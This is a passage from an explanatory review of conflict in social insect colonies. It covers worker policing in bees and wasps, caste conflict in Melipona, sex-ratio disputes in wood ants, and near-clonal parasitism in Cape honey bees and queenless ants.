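Policing changes the result much more. Suppose that nobody in the colony lays except the queen, and that a fraction *P* of any worker-laid eggs would disappear. The colony has *n* workers, and the queen lays *q* times as many male eggs as one laying worker would. A worker who starts to lay replaces (1 − *P*)/*q* of the queen's sons with her own, gaining 1/4 for each. She also reduces the colony's output of brothers and sisters by a fraction *c*/*n*. Laying leaves her worse off if

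*P* > 1 − *c*(1 + 4*r*) / (*n*/*q*)

With *r* = 0.3, *c* = 1 and 100 workers for each unit of *q*, the model predicts that no workers will lay only if policing removes more than 97.8% of worker-laid eggs. With 1,000 workers for each unit, policing must remove more than about 99.8%. One worker's labour matters less in a larger colony, so a smaller chance of raising a son is enough to make laying worthwhile. This fits the honey bee, in which policing is very effective but a few workers still lay.

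The model treats policing as fixed, although in nature policing and laying would evolve together. It can also be checked against queenless colonies, where policing normally stops. These colonies no longer produce young queens, so laying does less harm, and the expected proportion of workers that lay rises to 1 − *r* when *c* is 1. For honey bees the model predicts 70%, but the observed figure is about 36%. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a figure of about 40% as close to the theory, but they compare it with the 54% expected in colonies with a queen. The model is better at predicting which species should have more laying workers than at predicting how many.

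### Is the workers' altruism enforced?

If policing makes laying unprofitable, fewer workers should lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* with the honey bee and nine wasp species, the only species with all the necessary data. They defined the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. To find the proportion of workers that lay, they dissected workers or used earlier dissections, and counted those with an egg at least half grown.

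| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, queen present | Workers laying, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honey bee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
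| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

The correlation between policing and laying was −0.94, and it remained strong after adjusting for shared ancestry. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid in species where workers were more closely related, the opposite of what Hamilton's rule might suggest. In queenless colonies, workers laid less in species where they were more closely related, as the first section described. Wenseleers and Ratnieks explain the reversal by policing. Low relatedness favours policing, which suppresses laying while the queen is alive. When she dies, the direct effect of relatedness on restraint becomes visible.

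The correlation rests on only ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps, and it cannot show which trait changed first. Effective policing may discourage workers from laying, or policing may be more effective when few workers lay, because there are then more potential egg-eaters for each egg. When a honey bee colony loses its queen, the proportion of workers with active ovaries rises about 500-fold, so workers in a colony with a queen could lay more than they do. The rise is about 30-fold in the common wasp. But in the Norwegian and Saxon wasps the proportion barely changes, although policing in both is fairly effective. The threat of losing eggs seems to account for much of the restraint in honey bees and the common wasp, and for less of it in the other two species.

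Wenseleers and Ratnieks call the result "enforced altruism", meaning the level of altruism that selection favours in a group with coercion. They contrast this with voluntary altruism, the level that selection would favour without coercion. The term "enforced altruism" suits the honey bee, because relatedness alone would leave about half the workers laying eggs, and almost none do.

The word "enforced" can mislead, though. Most policing bees and wasps destroy the egg and leave the layer alone, so nothing compels her to work. A worker that refrains from laying also need not have lost an egg or noticed any threat. Over many generations, selection favours workers that do not lay eggs that would probably be destroyed, a response Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call "acquiescence".

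Policing also can't give workers a reason to work. In the model, a worker who lays eggs loses brothers and sisters, and that loss is weighted by her relatedness to them. If relatedness were zero, the loss wouldn't count, and laying would benefit her as long as any of her eggs survived. Policing reduces what she gains by laying, but she gains from helping only because she is related to the brood she raises. Wenseleers and Ratnieks accept that high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve. Policing makes altruism more common, but it also reduces the sacrifice involved, because a worker whose eggs would nearly all be removed gives up very little by not laying.

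### The Saxon wasp

Comparing colonies of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. The Saxon wasp seemed ideal for this, because some of its queens mate once and others mate two or three times. In 2000 Foster and Ratnieks reported that workers in a British population ate each other's eggs only if their queen had mated with more than one male. Across nine colonies, the percentage of adult males that were workers' sons rose with relatedness among workers, with a correlation of 0.82.

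Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the study in Denmark. They collected 23 nests, 11 of which still had a queen, and genotyped an average of 32 workers per nest and 38 males in each nest with a queen. They dissected the workers to count active ovaries, then used the counts and known laying rates to estimate that workers had laid 61–74% of the male eggs, depending on what share of the queen's eggs were male. Only 33% of the adult males were workers' sons, so more than half of the worker-laid eggs had been eaten.

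Neither the removal of eggs nor the share of males that were workers' sons varied significantly with relatedness. If the Danish population had shown a correlation as strong as the British one, the study would have had a 96% chance of detecting it. Pooling the colonies from both countries reduced the correlation to −0.02.

The nest's stage of development predicted the share of workers' sons far better, with few in young nests and many in nests near completion. A worker that lays early in the season slows the growth of the workforce on which all later reproduction depends, so laying does more harm then. Workers' sons were also much more common in the upper comb of small cells (57%) than in the lower combs of large cells (10%), where the queen probably spends more of her time. The British study controlled for neither factor. Bonckaert and colleagues suggest that its result either came from which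 nests and combs it happened to sample or reflects a real difference between the two populations.

The British result is also harder to explain by relatedness than it first appeared. Relatedness depends on the effective number of mates, which averaged only 1.74 for the multiply mated British queens. At that value, a worker is still more closely related to another worker's son (about 0.27) than to a brother (0.25). The multiply mated Danish queens averaged 2.08, at which policing would gain a worker about 0.005 in relatedness per egg. Workers in both populations therefore had little to gain genetically from adjusting their behaviour.

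Workers may also lack the information to adjust policing to their own colony's relatedness. Bonckaert and colleagues analysed 56 waxy compounds on the workers' bodies, which insects use to recognise one another. The variety of these compounds within a colony did not reflect how many times the queen had mated. Evolution could still adapt workers to the average relatedness in their species, which would explain why relatedness predicts policing across species but rarely among colonies of one species. Hammond and Keller had likewise found that colonies of four ant species differed in relatedness without the expected difference in how many males were workers' sons.

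### Egg-eaters that lay eggs

Some workers eat other workers' eggs to make room for their own, which biologists call *selfish policing*. The relatedness and efficiency explanations both leave this out. If the queen has mated once, a worker who eats a full sister's egg loses if she leaves the cell for the queen. But if she lays her own egg there, she replaces a nephew (relatedness 3/8) with a son (1/2) and gains 1/8. A laying worker can therefore benefit from eating her rivals' eggs without any gain in efficiency and however many males the queen has mated with.

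The tree wasp offers some evidence that workers can police even when queens have a low effective mating number. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight colonies with infrared cameras for 16 hours each. Queens in this species have an average effective mating number of only 1.15, yet 91% of worker-laid eggs disappeared within 16 hours, against 4% of queen-laid eggs. The queen ate about half of the removed eggs, and workers ate the other half. Workers also attacked other workers that were trying to lay, and stopped 43 of 299 attempts.

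In five of these attacks, all in the two colonies where workers laid the largest share of the eggs, the attacker had just laid an egg herself. The films show that selfish policing is possible in this species, but not how common it is, because it was unclear whether most of the other attackers laid eggs. Workers almost never ate the queen's eggs, although a worker would gain even more by replacing a brother with a son. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that the risk of killing a sister deters them, since many of the queen's eggs are female.

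Bumblebee queens also usually mate once, and their workers begin to lay late in the season. The queen eats many of the workers' eggs, but workers eat them too, and these workers may also be laying eggs themselves. When they are, they eat eggs to compete with other workers to produce males. This still reduces the number of workers' sons, and to an observer it looks the same as policing by workers that never lay. So policing under a once-mated queen is not, on its own, evidence for the efficiency explanation. Researchers also need to know whether the workers that eat eggs then lay their own.

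### Killing the queen

Workers that lose most of their eggs to the queen can kill her. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, and interpret this as a way to escape her policing. Bonckaert and colleagues describe queen-killing as common in the Saxon wasp's genus, and suggest it as a reason 12 of their 23 nests had no queen.

Relatedness affects who gains from the queen's death. If the workers all have the same father, even a worker that never lays gains 1/8 in relatedness for each male, because nephews replace brothers, but she loses if more than two fathers contribute equally. The queen's death also ends the supply of sisters, to whom workers are related by 3/4 under single mating. Killing her should therefore benefit workers only near the end of the season, when she has already laid the eggs that will become the next generation of queens.

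Loope reported in 2015 that yellowjacket workers killed their queen more often in colonies where the workers were more closely related to each other. The Danish Saxon wasps show a weak trend in the same direction. In Bonckaert and colleagues' per-nest figures, relatedness among workers averages 0.63 in queenless nests and 0.55 in nests with queens, but the values overlap widely and nobody saw how the missing queens died. Loope's result is better evidence that conflict within a species can vary with relatedness, even though the Saxon wasp's policing did not. It does not show how workers would detect their relatedness, or whether they respond to something else correlated with it.

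Some ant workers kill their mother even though they gain nothing from it. Takasuka and colleagues reported in 2025 that parasitic ant queens can induce workers of another species to do this. The parasite enters the host nest and sprays the resident queen with a fluid, probably formic acid. The workers then attack their mother as if she were an enemy. After she dies, the parasite lays eggs in the nest and the host workers raise the young.

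Yellowjacket workers that kill their queen can raise sons and nephews, whereas the ant workers lose the siblings their mother would have produced and raise the parasite's unrelated offspring, so only the parasite benefits. Her spray presumably exploits the workers' tendency to attack intruders, which would usually protect their own family.

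## Stingless bees and wood ants: conflicts over who becomes a queen and how many males to raise

In honey bees, wasps and bumblebees, the best-studied dispute is over who lays the male eggs. Colony members can also have different interests in which female larvae become queens and how much food goes to males rather than to young queens. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees from tropical America, larvae determine their own caste, and far more become queens than the colony can use. In the wood ant *Formica exsecta*, workers in some colonies kill many of their brothers.

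### A larva with enough food for either caste

A honey bee larva needs extra food to become a queen, because a queen is about twice the size of a worker, but a *Melipona* queen is no larger than a worker. The workers put all the food a larva will need into a cell, the queen lays an egg on top, and the workers seal the cell. Future queens and workers grow up in identical cells. Each female larva therefore has enough food to become either, and the adults cannot reach her to change the outcome.

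A *Melipona* colony reproduces by splitting, when a swarm of workers leaves with one queen and starts a new nest. The colony needs a young queen only when it splits or when the old queen is failing. But each female larva would gain by becoming that queen, because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, compare this to overgrazing on shared land. Each herder gains by adding animals, but all lose if everyone does. In the bees, the shared resource is the workforce, and each larva that becomes a queen makes it smaller.

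### The stable proportion of queens

How many larvae should become queens if each can determine her own caste? Suppose a colony rears *N* female larvae, a fraction *g* of them become queens, and every young queen has the same chance of heading the next swarm. If one more larva becomes a queen, her chance of heading the swarm is about 1/(*gN*), nearly all of it taken from her sisters. If her own success counts as 1 and a sister's counts as *r*, the relatedness between them, her net gain is (1 − *r*)/(*gN*).

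She also leaves the colony one worker short. It had about (1 − *g*)*N* workers, so if its output falls in proportion, it loses a fraction 1/((1 − *g*)*N*) of its swarms, which her sisters would have headed, and the same fraction of its males. If the males are worth *m* to her on the same scale, her loss is (*r* + *m*)/((1 − *g*)*N*). The gain and the loss are equal when

*g* = (1 − *r*) / (1 + *m*)

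Below this proportion, selection favours larvae that are more likely to become queens. Above it, selection favours larvae that are less likely to.

*Melipona* queens nearly always mate once, so *r* is 3/4. If the queen lays all the male eggs, the males are brothers worth 1/4, and the stable proportion is 1/5, or 20%. If workers lay them all, the males are nephews. Males then count as much as females in the long run, so a nephew is worth 3/4 and the stable proportion falls to 1/7, or 14%. Ratnieks (2001), in *Heirs and spares*, obtained the same two figures by working out when a rare gene variant could spread if it changed a larva's chance of becoming a queen.

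### Predictions and counts

Ratnieks cited early counts that seemed to fit the model, with 21–22% of females becoming queens, but these came from heavy pupae and from larvae that had received at least a quarter more food than usual. Later surveys found lower proportions. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 9.65% across 21 *Melipona* species, about half what the model predicts.

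Ferreira and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that output falls in proportion to the number of workers lost. A colony has to replace its dead workers before it can grow. On their average figures, a worker lives about 41 days and builds one brood cell every 20 days, so she raises about 1.8 female larvae in her life. One of these has to become a worker to replace her, which leaves 0.8 to add to the colony. If 45% of the female larvae became queens, each worker would leave only one worker behind, and the colony would never grow large enough to split.

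If *B* is the rate at which each worker raises female larvae and *μ* is the rate at which workers die, the workforce grows at a rate of *B*(1 − *g*) − *μ*. The production of males falls less steeply than the production of swarms, because the existing workers can go on raising males while they live. With both changes, the stable proportion becomes

*g* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *μ*/*B*) / (1 + 0.39*m*)

On average *μ*/*B* is about 0.54 and *m* about 0.35, which gives a stable proportion of about 10%.

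| *Melipona* species | Males that are workers' sons | Females becoming queens: observed | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | 0.9% | 11.2% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| *M. asilvai* | 19.9% | 7.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| *M. scutellaris* | 23.3% | 8.2% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| *M. subnitida* | 35.6% | 7.6% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| *M. bicolor* | 37.5% | 8.7% | 18.3% | 11.0% |
| *M. marginata* | 37.7% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 9.5% |
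| *M. quadrifasciata* | 63.6% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| *M. favosa* | 94.9% | 7.8% | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Average | 33.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% | 10.0% |

The revised model's prediction is much closer to the average, and the model uses measurements of how colonies grow. But Ferreira and colleagues built it knowing that the original predicted too many queens. Because the measurements are uncertain, the average prediction could be from 4.9% to 13.5%. Some species lacked their own figures for worker mortality or cell-building, so the team used averages across species.

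Relatedness is a less certain explanation for the differences between *Melipona* species. Both models predict fewer queens where more of the males are workers' sons, other things being equal, because a smaller workforce then raises fewer of a larva's nephews, who are more closely related to her than her brothers are. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in 2004 with four species and found the predicted order. Queens made up 15.8% of females in *M. beecheii*, where the queen lays all the male eggs, but 5.1% in *M. favosa*, where workers lay nearly all of them. *M. quadrifasciata* (8.6%) and *M. subnitida* (7.1%) were in between.

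The eight species in the table show no such clear order. *M. beecheii* still has the most queens, but *M. favosa* has slightly more queens than three species whose workers produce fewer of the males. Ferreira and colleagues consider their figures for individual species too imprecise to analyse these differences. They also point out that queens lay a higher proportion of female eggs in species where workers produce more of the males. This gives the colony more workers and partly offsets the predicted effect.

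### What happens to the surplus queens

Workers kill most of the surplus queens or chase them out of the nest soon after the queens emerge. By then each queen has eaten a full ration of food, and she cannot do a worker's job because she has no pollen baskets on her legs.

Surplus queens harm the colony out of proportion to their number. With the average figures in the revised model, the workforce would double in about 34 days if no larvae became surplus queens and in about 43 days if a tenth did. In the second case, the colony would also produce about a fifth fewer swarms.

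Killing the queens does little to discourage larvae from becoming queens. A larva's gain depends on her chance of heading a swarm relative to that of the other young queens. If workers kill queens at random, they reduce every queen's chance by the same proportion, so the calculation above does not change. Worker policing in honey bees is different because it specifically targets eggs laid by workers.

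Some biologists have suggested that the extra queens are spares in case the old queen dies. Ferreira and colleagues reject this as an explanation for such large numbers. Other stingless bees also lose queens, but in those species and in honey bees, where workers control the larvae's food, only about 0.07% of females become queens, less than a hundredth of the proportion in *Melipona*.

A few surplus queens do succeed elsewhere. Science News' *Lady MacBee* describes genetic evidence that young *M. scutellaris* queens can take over other colonies, which would make becoming a queen more worthwhile than it is in the models. Takeovers may not occur throughout the genus, since a genetic study of *M. beecheii* found no evidence of them.

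The surplus of queens may also affect the conflict over who lays the male eggs. *Melipona* workers often replace the queen's eggs with their own, and *Conflict over male parentage in stingless bees* (2004) suggests that they lose little by this because many of the replaced eggs would have become excess queens. The effect is probably small, since only about one female egg in ten becomes a queen.

### Bees whose workers control the food

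From relatedness alone, we would expect even more surplus queens in honey bees. With *r* at about 0.3 and *m* at 1/4, the original formula gives a stable proportion of 0.7/1.25, or 56%. Yet Wenseleers and Ratnieks put the actual figure at about 0.02% over a season. Workers rear a few larvae in large queen cells on a food called royal jelly, and give the rest too little food to become queens.

Adult workers have good reason to do this because, unlike the larvae, they have no stake in which larva becomes a queen, and they lose siblings if the workforce shrinks. Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen (2003), in *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera*, conclude that selection should favour control through feeding wherever workers can prevent excess queens with little effort. Controlling food also works better than killing queens later, because a larva given less food still becomes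 a worker.

Larvae can sometimes get around this control. Strassmann and Queller report that in some stingless bees, a larva in a worker's cell can tunnel into the next cell, eat its neighbour's food and become a queen. In others, a few larvae become very small queens on a worker's ration. In *Working-class royalty* (2005), Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues studied these dwarf queens in the Brazilian bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*.

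Only about 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens, but there are so many worker cells that dwarfs make up 86% of all queens reared. They make up only 22% of the queens that head colonies, which implies that a normal queen is about 20 times as likely as a dwarf to succeed. Workers can tell dwarfs from normal queens and kill the dwarfs more readily, so here killing does reduce the incentive to become a queen.

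*Melipona* may have begun in a similar way. Its ancestors probably reared queens in large cells, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that small queens from worker cells became so numerous that building large cells was no longer worthwhile. If so, workers lost control over which larvae became queens because larvae in worker cells developed into queens anyway.

### Why workers favour three times as much investment in females

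Colonies also divide food between young queens and males. In 1976, Robert Trivers and Hope Hare worked out how the queen's and the workers' interests differ over this split. Their calculation depends on how common each sex is in the population. Every female that mates needs a male, so if males are rare, each one has more offspring on average.

Suppose the population invests *F* in young queens and *M* in males. Food spent on males then yields *F*/*M* times as many descendants as the same amount spent on females. An individual related by *r<sub>f</sub>* to the females and *r<sub>m</sub>* to the males gains equally from both when

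*F*/*M* = *r<sub>f</sub>* / *r<sub>m</sub>*

A queen is related by 1/2 to both her daughters and her sons, so she favours dividing food equally between new queens and males. Workers with a single father are related by 3/4 to their sisters and 1/4 to their brothers, so they favour a 3:1 ratio of food for new queens to food for males. At that ratio, males have three times as many offspring per unit of food as new queens do, which exactly makes up for their lower relatedness to the workers.

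The difference shrinks as the queen mates with more males. With *k* equal fathers, workers favour a ratio of (1 + 2/*k*):1, which is 2:1 for two fathers and 1.2:1 for ten. It also shrinks if workers lay the male eggs. If the queen has mated once and workers produce all the males, sisters and nephews are worth the same to a worker, so she favours 1:1.

Trivers and Hare compared ant species whose colonies were likely to have a single queen that had mated once. Strassmann and Queller report that the ratio of female to male investment in these species was closer to 3:1 than to 1:1. This suggested that workers had more control over the ratio than the queen, but the comparison was not conclusive, because a species whose queens mated more often than expected, or whose workers laid some of the male eggs, should have a lower ratio even if workers were in full control.

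Investment is also hard to measure. Young queens are usually larger than males, so counting the two sexes is not enough, and body weight may not reflect the resources needed to raise each. A surplus of females can arise without conflict, because if brothers compete for the same mates, their mother also gains by raising fewer sons.

### Wood ants that kill their brothers

Better evidence came from species in which some queens mate once and others several times. The theory predicts that the two kinds of colony specialise in different sexes. Suppose half the queens in a population mate once and half mate twice, and that the population invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. A unit of food spent on males then yields 2.5 times as many descendants as one spent on females.

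| Father or fathers of the workers | Value of food spent on females | Value of food spent on males | Workers gain more by raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 | Females |
| Two | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 | Males |

Each colony does best by raising mainly the sex that is more valuable to its own workers, given what other colonies are doing. Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen developed this argument, called *split sex ratio* theory, in 1990 and 1991.

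In a 1996 paper, Liselotte Sundström, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller tested this prediction in *Formica exsecta*. As predicted, colonies whose queens had mated once raised mostly females, and colonies whose queens had mated several times raised mostly males. Strassmann and Queller write that many other species show the same pattern. Beekman and Ratnieks (2003), in *Power over reproduction in social hymenoptera*, count this pattern among the theory's successful predictions.

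Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller also found out how the difference arose. Queens in both kinds of colony laid the same proportion of male eggs, but workers in colonies with once-mated queens killed many of the male larvae.

This evidence is stronger than the comparison between species because both kinds of colony belong to the same species. If competition between brothers were the only reason for a surplus of females, it should affect both kinds of colony, and would not explain why they specialise in opposite sexes. Workers also kill males in the colonies where they are most closely related to their sisters, which fits the relatedness values.

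The killing wastes the food the colony has already given the larvae. It also harms the queen's genetic interests. She is equally related to her sons and daughters, so in a population that invests more in females, she would gain most by raising males.

### Power and information

We can use relatedness to work out what each individual would gain, but not who will get their way. *Reproductive conflicts in social animals* (Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks, 2003) uses the term *power* for the ability to act in a conflict over reproduction, and notes that models usually assume who is in control.

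In wood ants, the queen and the workers both have some power over the sex ratio. The queen determines an egg's sex by fertilising it or not, and the workers determine which larvae survive. Workers can kill male larvae but cannot make them female, so a queen could in principle stop her workers from raising mostly females by laying very few female eggs.

Power also depends on timing. Wood ant workers kill males while they are still larvae, so the colony can give the remaining food to females. *Melipona* workers are just as able to kill a surplus queen, but they can reach her only once she is an adult, when it is too late to make her a worker. Bourke adds that an individual in a larger colony generally has less power over which caste she becomes, but *Melipona* larvae keep this power because of how the bees build and fill the cells.

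Individuals also need information about their relatives. To favour females only when the queen has mated once, workers must distinguish male larvae from female ones and respond to something that varies with the number of fathers. *Formica exsecta* workers evidently do both. Saxon wasp workers do not seem to adjust their policing to the number of fathers, perhaps because they cannot detect it.

This kind of adjustment would be even harder for a *Melipona* larva, because she grows up alone in a sealed cell. If her queen had mated twice, the original formula would give a stable proportion of 40% instead of 20%. Ratnieks notes that her food, which 4 to 11 workers regurgitate into the cell, might contain some information about how closely related the workers are. But since *Melipona* queens rarely mate twice, there is probably little selection for larvae to use it.

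### Harm to traits that nobody disputes

So far, the harm from conflict has been in the disputed trait itself, such as too many queens or dead male larvae. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, argue that conflict can also harm traits on which everyone's interests agree. For example, a queen and her workers might favour different sex ratios but the same way of foraging.

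Rautiala and Gardner's model starts from one that R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Fisher treated an organism's traits as the coordinates of a point and assumed that one point is best. A mutation makes a random jump, and it spreads if it brings the organism closer to the best point. Rautiala and Gardner give two parties different best points and let each control some of the mutations. A mutation spreads if it moves the traits closer to the best point of the party that controls it, even if it moves them away from the other party's.

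For example, suppose a colony has two traits. The first is its sex ratio, on a scale where 0 is best for the queen and 1 is best for the workers. The second is its way of foraging, on a scale where 0 is best for both. The colony starts at the queen's best point, (0, 0), and a mutation controlled by the workers moves it to (0.9, 0.3). The distance to the workers' best point, (1, 0), falls from 1 to about 0.32, so the mutation spreads even though it makes foraging worse for everyone.

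Next, a mutation controlled by the queen moves the colony to (0.2, −0.5). The colony's distance from her best point falls from about 0.95 to 0.54, so this mutation spreads too, even though it moves foraging further from its best value. The conflict keeps the colony moving, so the shared trait never settles at its best value, whereas without the conflict every mutation that spread would bring the colony closer to a single best point.

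The disputed trait can also end up outside the range between the two best values. If the sex ratio starts at 0, the queen's best value, a mutation controlled by the workers can spread by moving it to 1.8, which is closer than 0 to the workers' best value of 1. A mutation controlled by the queen can then move the ratio to −1.5, which is closer to 0 than 1.8 is. If all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to leave the trait outside the range as inside it.

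The total harm grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits. If the parties have equal power and there are at least two traits, the colony is on average further from each party's best point than the two best points are from each other. In the long run, each party would do better to let the other have its way, but selection does not favour this because it would make the party that gave way worse off at the next step.

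The harm is greatest when the two parties have equal power, and falls as one gains control. Adult workers almost completely control the dispute over caste in honey bees, so it should do less damage than a dispute in which power is evenly divided.

The harm to undisputed traits disappears if each mutation affects only one trait. Mutations that affect foraging then have no effect on the sex ratio, so foraging can reach its best value even while the dispute over the sex ratio continues. Rautiala and Gardner call this *modularity* and suggest that it helped groups such as insect colonies evolve into more integrated units.

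These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from measurements of insects. The largest effects depend on assuming that each mutation alters every trait at random and that large changes are as likely as small ones. Rautiala and Gardner compared that case with complete modularity but did not study the range between them, where real colonies probably lie. The losses in *Melipona* and *Formica exsecta* do not test the model either, because they follow directly from the disputed traits.

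The model also suggests that everyone can be better off if individuals know less about their relatives. Information about kinship can give individuals different best points when they would otherwise share one, and the resulting conflict may harm each of them more than the information helps. For example, if wood ant workers could not detect how many fathers their colony had, workers in every colony would favour the same sex ratio, based on the average relatedness in the population. They would still disagree with their queen unless that average made sisters and brothers equally valuable to them.

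## The Cape honey bee and clonal ants: conflict among near-identical workers

The conflicts in honey bees, wasps, stingless bees and wood ants all depend on genetic differences between colony members. If the workers were copies of one another, each would be as closely related to her nestmates' young as to her own, and none could gain at another's expense. Some insects come close to this. In several ant species and one subspecies of honey bee, unmated workers can produce daughters nearly identical to themselves through *thelytoky*, the production of daughters from unfertilised eggs.

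How much conflict should remain depends on how similar the workers are. Suppose a nest contains two lineages of identical females, one common and one rare, related to each other by *r*. If an ant of the rare lineage lays extra eggs, she gains *b* daughters and the colony raises *d* fewer young of the common lineage. The extra laying benefits her if *b* > *rd* and harms the common lineage if *d* > *rb*. The two sides therefore disagree whenever *d*/*b*, the number of young lost for each extra daughter, lies between *r* and 1/*r*.

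| Relatedness between the lineages | Laying benefits both sides | Interests conflict | Laying harms both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*/*b* below 1 | Never | *d*/*b* above 1 |
| 0.99 | Below 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.01 | Above 1.01 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Above 2 |
| 0 | Never | At any loss | Never |

The conflict disappears among genetically identical ants, but an ant can still lay eggs at the wrong time and harm the whole colony, including herself. If two lineages are unrelated, any harm one does to the other is a conflict, however similar the ants within each lineage are.

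### Daughters without mating

The Cape honey bee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in the far south of South Africa. In most honey bees, a worker's unfertilised egg becomes a male. The cell that forms the egg has two sets of chromosomes and divides into nuclei with one set each. In Cape workers, two of these nuclei fuse, so the egg has two sets again and develops into a female. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, this happens in fewer than 1% of unfertilised eggs in ordinary populations and in more than 99% of those that Cape workers lay. The daughter is a near-copy of her mother, but she can have two copies of a gene variant of which her mother had only one.

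Thelytoky makes laying eggs more valuable to a worker. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker who replaces a sister with a nearly identical daughter gains about 0.7 in relatedness (1 against 0.3), compared with 0.25 for replacing a brother with a son. She benefits only if the daughter reproduces, either as a queen or by laying eggs as a worker.

Near-clonal reproduction by workers also removes the relatedness reason for policing. Another worker's daughter is a near-copy of that worker, so in a colony with *k* fathers, a worker's average relatedness to her is (2 + *k*)/(4*k*), the same as to a daughter of the queen. Eating the egg therefore gains nothing in relatedness, whatever the number of fathers. Yet Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks reported in 2003 that Cape workers police each other's eggs. Policing may make their colonies more productive, as the efficiency explanation proposes.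 Cape bees may also have inherited it from ancestors whose workers laid only male eggs.

### One worker's descendants in thousands of colonies

In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape colonies north, into the range of the savannah honey bee, *A. m. scutellata*. Cape workers entered the savannah bees' colonies and began to lay eggs. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports losses of thousands of colonies a year since then, over an area of about 275,000 square kilometres. All the parasitic workers in the savannah bee's range carry the genetic signature of a single worker. Cape workers vary genetically in how well they compete to reproduce, and this worker's lineage presumably outcompeted the others in the new hosts.

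Cape workers can get past both the host colony's usual defences, the queen's pheromones and policing by workers. They often activate their ovaries despite the queen, then produce a queen-like mixture of pheromones. Stephen Martin and colleagues reported in 2002 that the parasites' eggs also escape policing. The anarchistic workers of other honey bees have similar abilities, but they produce only sons, who cannot lay eggs. A parasitic Cape worker's daughters can do the same as their mother, so her success multiplies with each generation.

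These defences still have some effect. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can limit the queen-like secretions of parasitic workers. Savannah colonies also resist invasion to some extent and respond more strongly when parasites arrive repeatedly.

When these defences fail, the host queen disappears during the takeover, and no new host workers replace those that die. The remaining hosts feed the parasites' brood, which grows into more egg-layers that do little of the colony's work. The colony runs short of foragers and nurses and eventually dies. The parasites' lineage survives only if some of its workers get into another colony.

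The invaders are near-copies of each other, so they have almost no genetic reason to compete among themselves. Their similarity does not protect the host colony, because they are not close relatives of the bees whose labour they use. A Cape worker that laid fewer eggs could make the colony last longer, which might benefit her lineage if opportunities to move to new hosts were rare. Where new hosts are plentiful, a lineage can spread even though it kills each colony it enters.

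### The disputed genetics of thelytoky

Researchers have disagreed about whether one gene or several produce the Cape bee's unusual traits. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, published in 2016, linked them to several parts of the genome. In 2019 Aumer and colleagues compared workers from one Cape queen's colony and associated thelytoky with a change of a single DNA letter. Christmas and colleagues replied that year that this variant is common in some bee populations that do not reproduce by thelytoky. Three Cape queens that had developed from unfertilised eggs lacked it, so the variant seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for thelytoky.

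Yagound and colleagues tried to settle the genetic basis of thelytoky in 2020 by crossing Cape bees with savannah bees and then crossing the offspring back. Among 49 females from the second cross, thelytoky was associated only with variants of one gene on chromosome 11. These variants appeared in every Cape bee genome they examined and in none from other honey bees. The gene probably helps to separate chromosomes when cells divide, which would fit because thelytoky depends on two nuclei fusing.

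This is good evidence that one gene controls thelytoky, though 49 females is a small sample and an association in a cross doesn't show how the gene works. Parasitism could still involve several genes. To be a successful parasite, a worker also needs active ovaries, queen-like pheromones and eggs that escape removal, and other genes may well affect these traits.

### A cheater lineage in a queenless ant

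The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Its workers reproduce by thelytoky, and each ant normally lays eggs and tends brood while young, then forages when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that have more ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, and do almost nothing except lay eggs.

If the large ants had the same genes as their nestmates, they would be more like queens than cheats, and the small ants would pass on their own genes by feeding them. Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2008), in *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, used one marker from mitochondrial DNA and three from the rest of the genome to test whether they did. They found 30 combinations of variants, and most colonies contained more than one. Large and small ants differed strongly in which combinations they carried. One combination occurred only in large ants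 throughout the four generations sampled.

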